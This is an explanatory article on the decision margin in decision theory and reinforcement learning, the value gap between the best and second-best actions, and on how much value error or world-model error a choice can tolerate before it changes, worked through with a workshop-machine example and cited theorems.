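# Decision margin: how much model error an optimal action can tolerate

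## What is the decision margin?

The decision margin is the difference in value between the best action in a situation and the second best. It appears in decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how programs learn to act from rewards. Its main use is to express how much error a decision can tolerate. Anyone choosing between actions relies on estimates, such as forecasts or simulations, that are always somewhat wrong. The wider the margin, the larger these errors can be before they make a worse action look best.

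For example, suppose the owner of a workshop can either repair a worn machine now or keep running it. Repairing it is worth 8 for certain. Running it is worth 10 if it keeps working, which has probability 0.9, and 0 if it breaks. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for running the machine and 8 for repairing it, so running it is the best action and the margin is 9 − 8 = 1.

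The margin is a difference in expected value, so it doesn't depend on the actual outcome. The machine breaks one time in ten, and the owner then ends up 8 worse off than after a repair. Even then, running it without a repair was the better decision given the odds, and the margin was still 1.

The margin is the gap between the values of the best two actions, so adding a worse action doesn't change it. If the owner could also sell the machine for scrap at 3, the margin would stay the same. Adding a partial repair worth 8.6 would cut it to 0.4, even though the value of running on would not change. The margin therefore depends on the whole set of available actions, and leaving out a strong alternative overstates it.

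### From one choice to a sequence

Much of the literature deals with decisions that follow one another, where an action brings a reward now and also changes what is possible later. The standard framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of introductory notes, builds one from a few ingredients:

- a set of states, which are the situations the decision-maker can be in, with probabilities for the starting one
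- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state
- rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which reduces the weight of a reward with every step of delay

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter, and here it is 10 steps.

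A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Grand-Clément also allows policies that randomize or depend on the entire past, but an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

A decision-maker can compare actions by their action-values. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the machine example above, nothing follows the single choice, so Q is just the expected payoff. Suppose instead that the workshop keeps the machine and γ is 0.9. The best continuation is worth 20 after a repair and 18 on average after running the machine without one. Then repairing has an action-value of 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26, and running on has 9 + 0.9 ×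 18 = 25.2. The immediate payoffs are the same as before, but including future rewards makes repairing the better action by 0.8.

With action-values in hand, the definition is one line. If a₁ is the best action in state s and a₂ the second best, the decision margin is

g(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂).

When two actions tie for best, the margin is zero, and it does not matter which one the decision-maker takes. Every state has its own margin, so a policy can tolerate large model errors in most states but only small ones in a few.

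The margin has the same unit as the rewards. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the optimal policies. Adding a constant doesn't change the margin either, but multiplying the rewards multiplies the margin by the same number. If an owner switches from dollars to cents, a margin of 1 becomes 100. A margin is therefore large or small only relative to errors in the same unit.

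Q assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, so the margin measures the loss from a single departure from the optimal policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a two-state example. An agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a one-in-two chance of landing permanently in a bad state, or it can abstain and get nothing. The value of the bad state is set so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε. An agent that eats once and abstains ever after therefore loses ε, while one that eats at every opportunity loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε when γ is 0.9. I expect this difference to matter more in practice for wrong estimates than for one-off slips, because a decision-maker with a fixed wrong ranking of actions will repeat the mistake each time it returns to the same state.

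### True margin and model margin

The owner gets the number 0.9 from a world model, which is a description or simulator that predicts what follows from each action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a predictor of the next state and reward from the current state and action, and warns against equating it with a perfect simulator. In robotics and video prediction, a world model is usually a large neural network, but for the owner's machine it can be a failure rate written in a maintenance log.

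A model can look convincing and still not help with a choice. For example, a simulator could show the machine wearing out in lifelike detail but get the frequency of breakdowns badly wrong. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey centred on robots, distinguishes merely plausible predictions from controllable ones, which respond correctly to a change of action, and actionable ones, which measurably improve decisions or learning.

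So there are two margins to keep apart. The true margin uses the actual action-values, and the model margin uses the model's estimates. Here is what happens to the owner under five different models, when the true probability of holding is 0.9 and the true margin is 1:

| Model's probability of holding | Estimated value of running on | Best action in the model | Model margin | True loss from taking it |
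|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | run on | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | run on | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 8.4 | run on | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | repair | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | repair | 3.0 | 1 |

The worst model in the table has the largest model margin. A model margin is the gap between the model's estimates for its first- and second-ranked actions, so it can never be negative, and it can be wide even when the first-ranked action is wrong. A wide model margin alone is therefore poor evidence that the ranking is right. The true margin does protect the choice, because the best action stays on top if every estimate is off by less than half of that margin, but the owner cannot read the true margin off the model.

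The last column is the decision loss, or regret, which is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action taken. With two actions, the regret from a wrong choice equals the true margin. With more than two, it is at least that large, because the decision-maker may choose an action worse than the runner-up.

### Where the idea and its names come from

The idea came to reinforcement learning from classification, the problem of guessing a label from features. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, work with two labels, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that the label is 1 given features x. The best rule guesses 1 when η(x) is above one half. When η(x) is near one half, a small error in estimating it can change the guess. Their margin assumption limits how often such cases occur. It requires the probability that η(X) lies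 within a distance t of one half, excluding exact ties, to be at most C₀tᵅ for some constants C₀ and α. A larger α makes such cases rarer, and α = 0 imposes no real restriction.

To treat classification as a decision, suppose a correct guess has reward 1 and a wrong guess has reward 0. Guessing 1 then has expected value η and guessing 0 has expected value 1 − η, so the two differ by |2η − 1|, twice the distance of η from one half. The same expression appears in Audibert and Tsybakov's formula for the loss from guessing against the best rule.

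In 2011 Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to MDPs to explain why practitioners often saw agents perform almost perfectly while the estimated action-values were still far from correct. On the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, an agent could take the optimal number of steps every time with quite inaccurate values. Farahmand's explanation is that accuracy beyond a certain point no longer affects the choice when the gap between the actions' values is large, and that an agent may well choose wrongly when the gap is tiny but loses little by doing so. Farahmand replaced the distance from one half with this gap, kept the form of the margin assumption, and proved that when small gaps are rare, performance loss shrinks faster than value error.

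That analysis covers two actions, so the gap is the absolute difference between their values. Bellemare and colleagues use "action gap" to mean the difference in value between the optimal and second-best actions. This definition works for any number of actions and is the same as the decision margin.

Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite both of these papers in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* and call the same difference the "decision margin". They present it as a measure of how accurately one must estimate action-values to identify the best action. They compute it separately for the true world and for the model, the same distinction as in the table above. They define it for a complete history of actions and outcomes rather than for a current state, because they study worlds in which the distant past still affects what happens next. In some of these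 worlds, no classical model with finite memory reliably preserves the right choice.

A reader who goes to the literature will meet several other names:

- "Suboptimality gap" is common in the theory of learning algorithms. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it for each action separately, as the value of the best action minus the value of that one. Scrapping the machine at 3 has a suboptimality gap of 6, and running it on has a gap of 0.
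- "Minimum gap", in the same paper, is the smallest positive suboptimality gap across all states, actions and time steps. It describes a whole problem with one number.
- "Action margin" appears in *ReplayLens* (2026), a paper on how agents make use of past outcomes, for the winning action's score minus the best competitor's.
- "Decision margin" can also refer to costs, where lower is better. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-JEPA*, a paper on world models for robot control and driving, use it this way, so the subtraction runs from the runner-up's cost down to the winner's.

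These quantities are closely related, but they can differ when actions tie for best. If running on and repairing were both worth 9 and scrapping were worth 3, the decision margin would be 0, while the smallest positive suboptimality gap would be 6. Usage also varies. Work on bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, sometimes uses "action gap" for each action's shortfall from the best, so readers may need to check which definition a theorem uses.

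Liu and colleagues also use an example to show why the gap between the top two actions should be measured separately. A model predicts the costs of 63 candidate actions correctly, except that it swaps the costs of the best and second-best. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings is about 0.99995, but the model selects the second-best action, and the loss is the entire margin.

### Three meanings of "robust"

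Papers on this subject often call a decision robust, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Suppose the owner's best guess is still that the machine holds with probability 0.9, but any probability from 0.7 to 0.95 seems possible. Continuing to run the machine is then worth between 7 and 9.5.

One meaning is that the best action stays the same across the whole range. That isn't true here, because at 0.7 repairing is better by 8 to 7. Bellemare and colleagues mean this kind of stability when they credit a larger action gap with "robustness to estimation error", and Lumbreras and colleagues also mean it when they treat the true margin as a measure of how robust the optimal policy is.

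Another is that the chosen action still performs well even if it is no longer the best. An owner who keeps running the machine gets an expected 7 at the bottom of the range, 1 less than a repair would have brought, which may be acceptable. In an MDP, the corresponding calculation finds a fixed policy's lowest expected return over all the transition probabilities under consideration.

"Robust" can also describe a policy designed for the worst case from the start. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case expected return. For the machine, the worst-case expected return is 7 for running on and 8 for repairing, so the robust policy is to repair. If the probability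 really is 0.9, protecting against the worst case lowers the owner's expected return by 1.

The best action can stay the same even when its value falls sharply. If a fall in prices took 7 off the value of both actions, running on would be worth 2 and repairing 1. The margin would still be 1 and the best action would be the same, but the owner would be far poorer. Conversely, when two actions are nearly equal in value, a very small error can change the choice with almost no loss of value. The decision margin directly indicates only whether the choice changes, and a large margin at the best estimate does not mean that a worst-case policy would pick the same action.

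## How wrong can the estimated values be before the choice changes?

If every estimate is off by less than half the true margin, the best action still has the highest estimate. Farahmand proved this half-margin rule for two actions, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning*, proved it for any finite number of actions.

### The proof

In a single state, let Q(a) be the true value of action a and Q̂(a) its estimate. The value error e is the largest difference between Q(a) and Q̂(a) over all available actions. Let a₁ be the best action, b any other action, and g the true margin, and suppose e < g/2.

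1. The estimate for the best action is at most e too low, so Q̂(a₁) ≥ Q(a₁) − e.
2. The estimate for b is at most e too high, so Q̂(b) ≤ Q(b) + e.
3. No other action is worth more than the runner-up, so Q(b) ≤ Q(a₁) − g.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give Q̂(b) ≤ Q(a₁) − g + e.
5. Subtracting line 4 from line 1 gives Q̂(a₁) − Q̂(b) ≥ g − 2e, which is positive because e is less than g/2.

Since b could be any other action, a₁ has the highest estimate. The proof doesn't depend on the number of actions, so a choice among a thousand actions tolerates the same value error as a choice between two with the same margin. In practice, though, the largest of a thousand errors will usually be bigger than the larger of two.

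Li and colleagues compare the largest error in any state with the smallest margin in any state, which covers all states at once. Someone who faces only one decision can use the margin of the state they are in.

For the workshop owner, running the machine is worth 9, repairing it is worth 8, and the tolerance is 0.5. If the owner estimates these values at 8.6 and 8.4, each off by 0.4, the owner still runs the machine. If both estimates are 8.5, the actions tie, and if they are 8.4 and 8.6, the owner repairs it.

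For any margin g, lowering the best action's estimate by g/2 and raising the runner-up's by g/2 makes the two equal, so no rule based on the value error alone can guarantee a larger tolerance. Lumbreras and colleagues write that a perturbation of "up to" half the margin cannot change the optimal action, but an error of exactly half can produce a tie, and the choice then depends on how the decision-maker breaks it.

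### When larger errors are harmless

The half-margin rule covers the worst combination of errors, in which the estimate for the best action is too low and the estimate for a rival is too high. Many larger errors leave the choice unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives an example with two states whose true values are 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but rank the states correctly, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but reverse the ranking. Both errors exceed half the gap, which is 2.5, so the rule gives no guarantee in either case.

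The exact condition comes from keeping the signs of the errors. Write d(a) = Q̂(a) − Q(a), which is positive when the estimate is too high. The best action keeps the highest estimate exactly when, for every other action b,

d(b) − d(a₁) < Q(a₁) − Q(b).

This only rearranges Q̂(a₁) > Q̂(b), but it shows that the difference between the two errors is what matters. It also sets a separate limit on that difference for each rival action. Scrapping the machine is worth 3, which is 6 less than running it, so the owner could overvalue scrapping by 5.9 and still choose correctly if the other two estimates were right.

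If the owner knows one of the two leading values exactly, the other estimate can be off by up to the full margin. Repairing is worth 8 for certain, so the estimate for running the machine can be too low by anything less than 1, or too high by any amount. This is why the earlier model with a probability of 0.84 led to the right choice, even though its estimate of 8.4 was off by 0.6, more than half the margin. More generally, if the best action's estimate is off by at most u and a rival's by at most v, the best action stays ahead whenever u + v is less than the gap between their true values. Farahmand uses this sum instead of the larger error in one part of the proof.

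An error shared by all actions cancels when the actions are compared. If the owner overestimates prices and values both actions 7 too high, the estimates are 16 and 15. The choice is still right, even though each error is fourteen times the tolerance of 0.5. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) use this to argue that an agent may as well learn differences in value directly. Their method trains a network to predict how much better one state is than another. On 49 Atari games, it performed competitively with a version of PPO, a standard algorithm, that used an ordinary value estimate.

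Learning differences can also make the estimates less accurate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study rewards that combine a part that depends on the action with an arbitrary part that depends only on the context. Human ratings might have this form if some prompts attract higher scores whatever the response. Fitting differences between actions in the same context removes the shared part, so failing to model that part no longer causes error. But for linear models, they find that neither fitting differences nor fitting rewards directly is always better. When the shared part causes little error, fitting differences can increase the variance of the estimates, because the actions' features may differ too little to determine the fit well.

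In sequential problems, an error shared by all later actions can also change the current choice. In the version of the machine example where repairing had an action-value of 26 and running on had 25.2, the owner might overestimate by 1 the value of every action available after running on. This doesn't affect the later choices, because the error is the same for every action. But after discounting, it adds 0.9 to the estimated value of running on now, raising it to 26.1, so the owner wrongly runs the machine on instead of repairing it.

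### A test that uses only the model

The owner can't see the true margin, so a test has to use the model margin ĝ and a bound ε on the value error, which might come from comparing past estimates with results. If ĝ is greater than 2ε, the model's choice is the best action.

The proof is the earlier one with the true and estimated values swapped. Let â be the action with the highest estimate and b any other. Then Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − ε, while Q(b) ≤ Q̂(b) + ε ≤ Q̂(â) − ĝ + ε. Subtracting gives

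Q(â) − Q(b) ≥ ĝ − 2ε > 0.

Suppose the estimates are 9.3 for running the machine and 8.1 for repairing it, and the owner is sure that both are within 0.4 of the true values. The model margin is 1.2, which is more than twice the error bound (0.8), so running the machine is the best action and its true lead is at least 0.4. If the owner can only be sure that the estimates are within 0.7, the test fails, because the true values could be 8.6 for running and 8.8 for repairing. Running the machine might still be the best action, but the owner can't be sure of that from these estimates.

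The test is reliable only if the error bound is valid. The worst model in the earlier table has a model margin of 3.0 but undervalues running the machine by 4, so any valid bound on its error is at least 4 and the model fails the test. The bound must also hold for all the actions at once. A bound that holds for a typical action may be too small for the chosen one, since picking the highest estimate favours actions that the model overestimates.

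The same bound implies that the model margin differs from the true margin by at most 2e, or |ĝ − g| ≤ 2e. The highest and second-highest values each differ by at most e between the true values and the estimates, even if different actions occupy the top two places. For the second-highest, at least two actions have true values of Q(a₂) or more, so at least two have estimates of Q(a₂) − e or more, and the second-highest estimate can't be lower than that. Swapping the true values and the estimates in this argument shows that it can't be higher than Q(a₂) + e. With a true margin of 1 and errors of up to 0.4, the model margin can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8.

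Confirming that a choice is right therefore takes more accuracy than choosing correctly. The decision-maker chooses correctly whenever g is more than 2e, but is sure to pass the test only when g is more than 4ε, because errors may shrink the model margin by up to 2ε. For the machine, any error below 0.5 leaves the choice unchanged, but the owner needs an error bound below 0.25 to be sure of confirming it. A model margin close to the true margin doesn't show that the choice is right. If the owner swapped the values of the two actions, the model margin would still equal the true margin of 1, but the choice would be wrong.

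Many algorithms use a separate interval for each action's value, so the uncertainty can differ between actions. The algorithm in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) drops an action once the upper end of its interval falls below a lower bound on the best achievable value. As long as the intervals are valid, this never removes an optimal action, so if only one action is left, it is optimal.

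### Ties

The half-margin rule can't apply when actions tie for best, because the margin is zero and no error is below zero. The test above can't succeed either, because the model margin is at most 2ε for any valid ε.

In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) avoid this problem by measuring the gap between the best action and the best strictly worse one. In the earlier example of a tie, with two actions worth 9 and scrapping worth 3, this gap is 6. The half-margin proof then works with b restricted to strictly worse actions. If the value error is below 3, scrapping can't have the highest estimated value, so the owner loses nothing, although small errors decide which of the two best actions the owner takes. If all the actions tie, there is no worse action, and Hu and colleagues set the gap to 0, even though no error can cause a loss.

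Which definition a theorem needs depends on what it promises:

- To guarantee that a particular action stays on top, the decision margin has to be positive. Li and colleagues assume a unique optimal policy for this reason, and they show that it implies a positive margin in every state.
- To guarantee only that the chosen action has the highest true value, the gap to the best strictly worse action is enough. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) has a theorem of this kind for whole policies, which preserves the optimal value and leaves open which of several tied policies the planner picks. It requires a finite set of policies. If randomized policies were allowed, one that took a worse action one time in a thousand would be almost as good as the best, and the gap could be made as small as one liked.
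- Results about how often small margins occur usually leave out exact ties. Farahmand's assumption counts only gaps above zero, because a wrong pick between equal actions costs nothing.

The gap to the best strictly worse action is hard to estimate from a model because a small error in the values can change it by a large amount. If the estimates for the tied actions were 9.001 and 9, the estimated gap would be 0.001, when the true gap is 6. The decision margin would change only from 0 to 0.001. Its error is bounded by |ĝ − g| ≤ 2e, but no similar bound exists for the other gap, so a decision-maker who has only estimates should use the decision margin.

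An algorithm that keeps collecting data until one action is provably best may never stop if two actions tie for best. The usual remedy is to accept an action that is nearly the best. *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (2026) uses a rule that stops when no rival's upper bound exceeds the leading action's lower bound by more than a chosen tolerance, which puts the leading action within that tolerance of the best. The algorithm in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) picks at random among the remaining actions once their bounds are close enough.

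Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, shows that standard confidence intervals for the value of the best policy can fail when several policies tie for best. That value is a maximum, and at a tie a small change in the data can switch which policy attains it. Wei applies the analysis to a trial that randomized the daily notifications of an alcohol-reduction app, where several actions may be nearly equally good.

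### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average error. This is often the error in predicted outcomes, which would have to be converted into error in action-values before the half-margin rule could be applied. Even then, an average wouldn't be enough, because the rule limits the largest error. Suppose the owner has ten options. Running the machine is worth 9, repairing it is worth 8, and the other eight are worth 3 each. Model A values repairing at 9.2 and gets every other value right. Model B gets every value wrong by 0.4, some too high and some too low.

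| | Average absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Largest error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.2 | repair (wrong) |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 | run on (right) |

Model A has the smaller error by both averages, and both averages are below 0.5, but it leads to the wrong choice. All of its error is in the runner-up's estimated value, and including the eight irrelevant options lowers both averages.

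A small enough average error across the actions in a state still guarantees the right choice. A wrong choice requires the absolute errors on two actions to add up to at least the margin g, so with n actions, an average absolute error below g/n rules it out. For ten actions and a margin of 1, the threshold is 0.1, so Model A's average of 0.12 is slightly too high. With two actions, the threshold is g/2, as in the half-margin rule. But reported averages usually cover many states too, and a large error in a rare state barely changes them.

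Training that reduces the average error can make the choices worse. Weaver and Baxter construct a two-state problem in which the true values are 0.64 and 1.44. The learner starts with estimates of −20 and −10, which are far off but in the right order. Training to minimize the squared error changes them to 1.76 and 0.88, which are much closer to the true values but in the wrong order. The learner has only one adjustable number, and no value of it gives both a good fit and the correct order.

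They also found the effect in backgammon. They trained a simple network by letting it observe games, and checked its estimates on 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. During one run, the network's share of wins against a fixed opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The average squared error of its estimates rose at first, then fell by half while its play continued to get worse.

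## How accurate must a world model be to stay within the margin?

The half-margin rule limits the error in action-values, but a world model's errors are usually in the rewards or the transition probabilities. To apply the rule, we have to convert these errors into value errors, and small ones add up over many steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.5, a transition error below about 0.0028 guarantees the right choice when the discount factor γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, the error must be below about 0.000025 for the same guarantee.

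### From model error to value error

Two numbers describe how wrong the model is, each taken at its worst over all states and actions:

- The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between the predicted and the true expected reward.
- The transition error ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the true probabilities for the next state. This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a machine holds with probability 0.9 and the model's figure is 0.84, the distance is 0.06.

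Many papers add up the absolute differences instead, which gives twice the number (0.12 for the machine).

Write V(s) for the value of the best action in state s, and span V for the largest state value minus the smallest. Hats mark the model's versions. The action-values are then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E_P[V] and Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ·E_P̂[V̂],

where E_P averages over the next state with the true probabilities and E_P̂ with the model's. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and removing γ·E_P̂[V], splits the value error into three parts:

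Q̂ − Q = (r̂ − r) + γ(E_P̂[V] − E_P[V]) + γ·E_P̂[V̂ − V].

1. The reward part, r̂ − r, is at most ε_R in size.
2. The middle part comes from probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. There is at most ε_P of it, and moving it from one state to another changes the average by at most ε_P·span V. After discounting, this is γ·ε_P·span V.
3. The last part comes from errors in the value of the next state. If e is the largest value error in any state, the highest estimate in each state is within e of the highest true value, as before, so this part is at most γe.

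Together, e ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_P·span V + γe. Solving for e gives

e ≤ (ε_R + γ·ε_P·span V)/(1−γ).

Hardt and Recht (2021) prove a sharper version for exact rewards in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. They keep the middle part instead of replacing it with ε_P·span V.

### The accuracy limits

The half-margin rule requires e to be below g/2, so the model is accurate enough if

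ε_R + γ·ε_P·span V < g(1−γ)/2.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every state value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so span V is at most 1/(1−γ). This gives two simple limits:

- If the model's rewards are exact, ε_P < g(1−γ)²/(2γ) is enough.
- If its transitions are exact, ε_R < g(1−γ)/2 is enough.

For a margin of 0.5, the limits are:

| γ | Effective horizon | Limit on reward error | Limit on transition error |
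|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.0028 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00000025 |

Reward and transition errors in a model share the same allowance. At γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.0125 uses half of it, leaving room for a transition error of at most 0.0014.

A single choice tolerates much more model error. In the one-off version of the machine example, the owner chooses correctly whenever the estimated probability of holding is above 0.8, so the estimate can be almost 0.1 too low.

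Knowing the actual span of the state values can allow a much larger transition error. In the sequential version of the example, the margin was 0.8, with rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.9. If the owner knows only the range of the rewards, span V could be as large as 100, so the transition error has to be below 0.00044. If the owner also knows that every state is worth between 16 and 26, span V is at most 10 and the limit rises to 0.0044.

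Without such knowledge, the formula can't be improved much. Suppose the owner is choosing between two new machines. Each earns 1 a month until it breaks, and the owner can't replace it. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a machine that breaks with probability p each month is worth 1/(1 − 0.9(1−p)). Machine A never breaks, so it is worth 10. Machine B breaks with probability 0.006, so it is worth 9.49, and the margin is 0.51. The formula allows a transition error of about 0.0028. A model that gives both machines a breakage probability of 0.003 is off by 0.003 for each, just over this limit, and it values both at 9.74, so they tie. With slightly larger errors in the same directions, the owner would buy the worse machine.

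### Why distance in time makes the demand so severe

The tolerable reward error shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, and the tolerable transition error shrinks roughly in proportion to (1−γ)². One factor of 1−γ arises because the planner uses the same faulty model at every step, so errors accumulate over an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps.

The other factor comes from how much a single mistake can change the total. A wrong reward changes it by ε_R at that step and leaves the rest of the predicted future the same. After a wrong transition, the prediction continues from the wrong state, which may be worth up to 1/(1−γ) more or less than the right one. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

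The second factor disappears when less depends on each transition. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which one to run. A world model could predict a run in H stages, such as preprocessing and training, and then estimate the final score, which lies between 0 and 1. If each stage has a transition error of at most ε_sim and the scoring has an error of at most ε_eval, the value error is at most H·ε_sim + ε_eval. The paper combines this bound with the half-margin rule to show that the choice loses nothing if the gap between the best two programs is more than twice the bound. With ten stages, exact scoring and a gap of 0.5, the transition error at each stage can be anything less than 0.025, which is nine times the limit for a ten-step horizon with a reward at every step.

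The second factor also disappears when mistakes are easy to undo. If the agent can get from any state to any other in ten steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then every state's value is within about 10 of the best state's, however long the horizon. For a margin of 0.5 at γ = 0.99, the limit on transition error is then about 0.00025 instead of 0.000025. This is still strict because the errors add up over about a hundred steps.

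Without discounting, 1/(1−γ) is infinite and the formula no longer gives a limit. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) covers undiscounted tasks in which each step has a cost and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. Its error bound holds only under a condition that involves both the model's accuracy and the policy's expected cost in the model. The condition is needed because, even when the model's error is small, a policy that always reaches the goal in the model might sometimes get stuck forever in reality, which would make its true expected cost infinite.

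### The simulation lemma and its tight form

The best-known result on model error is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It takes one fixed policy π and bounds the difference between its value in the model and its true value. For rewards between 0 and 1,

|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_P/(1−γ)².

The right-hand side is the same as in the bound derived above, with span V at its maximum of 1/(1−γ). But the earlier bound is about optimal values, and the best policy in the model may not be the best in reality. Even if the model gives the true optimal policy exactly the right value, it may overvalue another policy and rank it higher. One therefore has to apply the lemma to every policy. If no policy's value is off by more than some amount, the highest value isn't either.

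Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound is much too large when the model error is large. The usual proof assumes that the model can misplace another ε_P of probability at every step. After enough steps, the misplaced probability would total more than 1, which is impossible.

Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the true and predicted distributions have in common. At each step, at least a fraction 1−ε_P of this overlap survives, so after t steps at least (1−ε_P)ᵗ is left. Adding up the discounted rewards gives, for exact rewards,

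|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε_P)).

In effect, the transition error lowers the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε_P). No smaller bound is possible. In the paper's example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step in reality, but in the model the agent leaves that state with probability ε_P at each step and receives no reward afterwards. The model above undervalued machine A in the same way. The proof also works when the policy's first action is fixed to any given action, so the bound applies to optimal action-values as well.

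At γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Transition error | Original lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 18.0 | 6.4 |

For a margin of 0.5, the tight bound raises the limit on transition error only from 0.00278 to 0.00285, so the model must still be extremely accurate. The tight bound helps more when the margin is large. If the first action decides almost everything and the margin is 8, the limit rises from 0.044 to 0.074. Once the transition error exceeds about 0.11, the original bound is larger than 10 and gives no information, while the tight bound still does.

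*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version of the lemma for policies that depend on the whole history, allowing for errors in both the model's rewards and its transitions.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures the error in the dynamics by the distance between the predicted state and the true one. Total variation distance is a poor measure when states are continuous and the dynamics are deterministic. If a model predicts a robot arm's position one millimetre off, it puts all its probability on the wrong state, so the total variation error ε_P is 1. The paper assumes that the dynamics, rewards and policy are all smooth, so that an error in the state is multiplied by at most k per step. The bound multiplies the dynamics error by a term proportional to 1/((1−γ)(1−γk)). At γ = 0.9, this fraction is 100 if errors keep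 their size (k = 1) but only 18 if they halve at each step. The lemma gives no bound if γk is 1 or more, and it doesn't cover policies that switch abruptly between actions when the state crosses a threshold.

### Why the limit is usually too strict

A model within the limit always leads to the right choice, but many models far outside it also lead to the right choice. This is because the formula is based on the worst case, in which every error is as large as the largest one, affects value as much as possible, and favours the wrong action.

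In practice, errors often cancel. Suppose the model overstates the monthly breakage probability of both new machines by 0.01, more than three times the limit. The model's values are then 9.17 for machine A and 8.74 for machine B. Both are off by more than 0.7, but A's is still higher, so the owner buys the right machine. A model that was off by only 0.003 produced a tie because its errors for the two machines went in opposite directions.

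Some transition errors also have no effect on value. If the model confuses two states that are worth the same, ε_P can be large while E_P̂[V] and E_P[V] are equal. Hardt and Recht therefore keep the difference between these two expectations in their bound, and they emphasize that only predictions of the optimal value matter. This is hard to use because the decision-maker doesn't know V.

*Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) discusses a bound that uses the model's own value function V̂ instead of V. It limits the loss from following the model's policy to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest difference between E_P̂[V̂] and E_P[V̂]. If the difference is zero everywhere, the policy is optimal, however badly the model predicts other things. The owner can compute V̂, unlike V, and could then record which states actually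 follow each action and compare their average V̂ with the model's prediction. Swapping the model and the true world in the derivation above turns this difference into the bound on value error required for the test on the model margin.

A model's errors may also be in states the agent never reaches. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári give an example in which the agent's best action is to stay where it is. If it moved to a fork instead, the model would lead it to take the wrong branch. The worst-case loss over all states is therefore large, but an agent that starts in the first state stays there and loses nothing.

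Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the model's best policy is at most the sum of two value errors, one for the true optimal policy and one for the model's policy. A wrong first action loses at least the margin g, so if this sum is below g, the first action must be right. Each error depends only on the states that its policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) bounds a policy's value error by the model's errors weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

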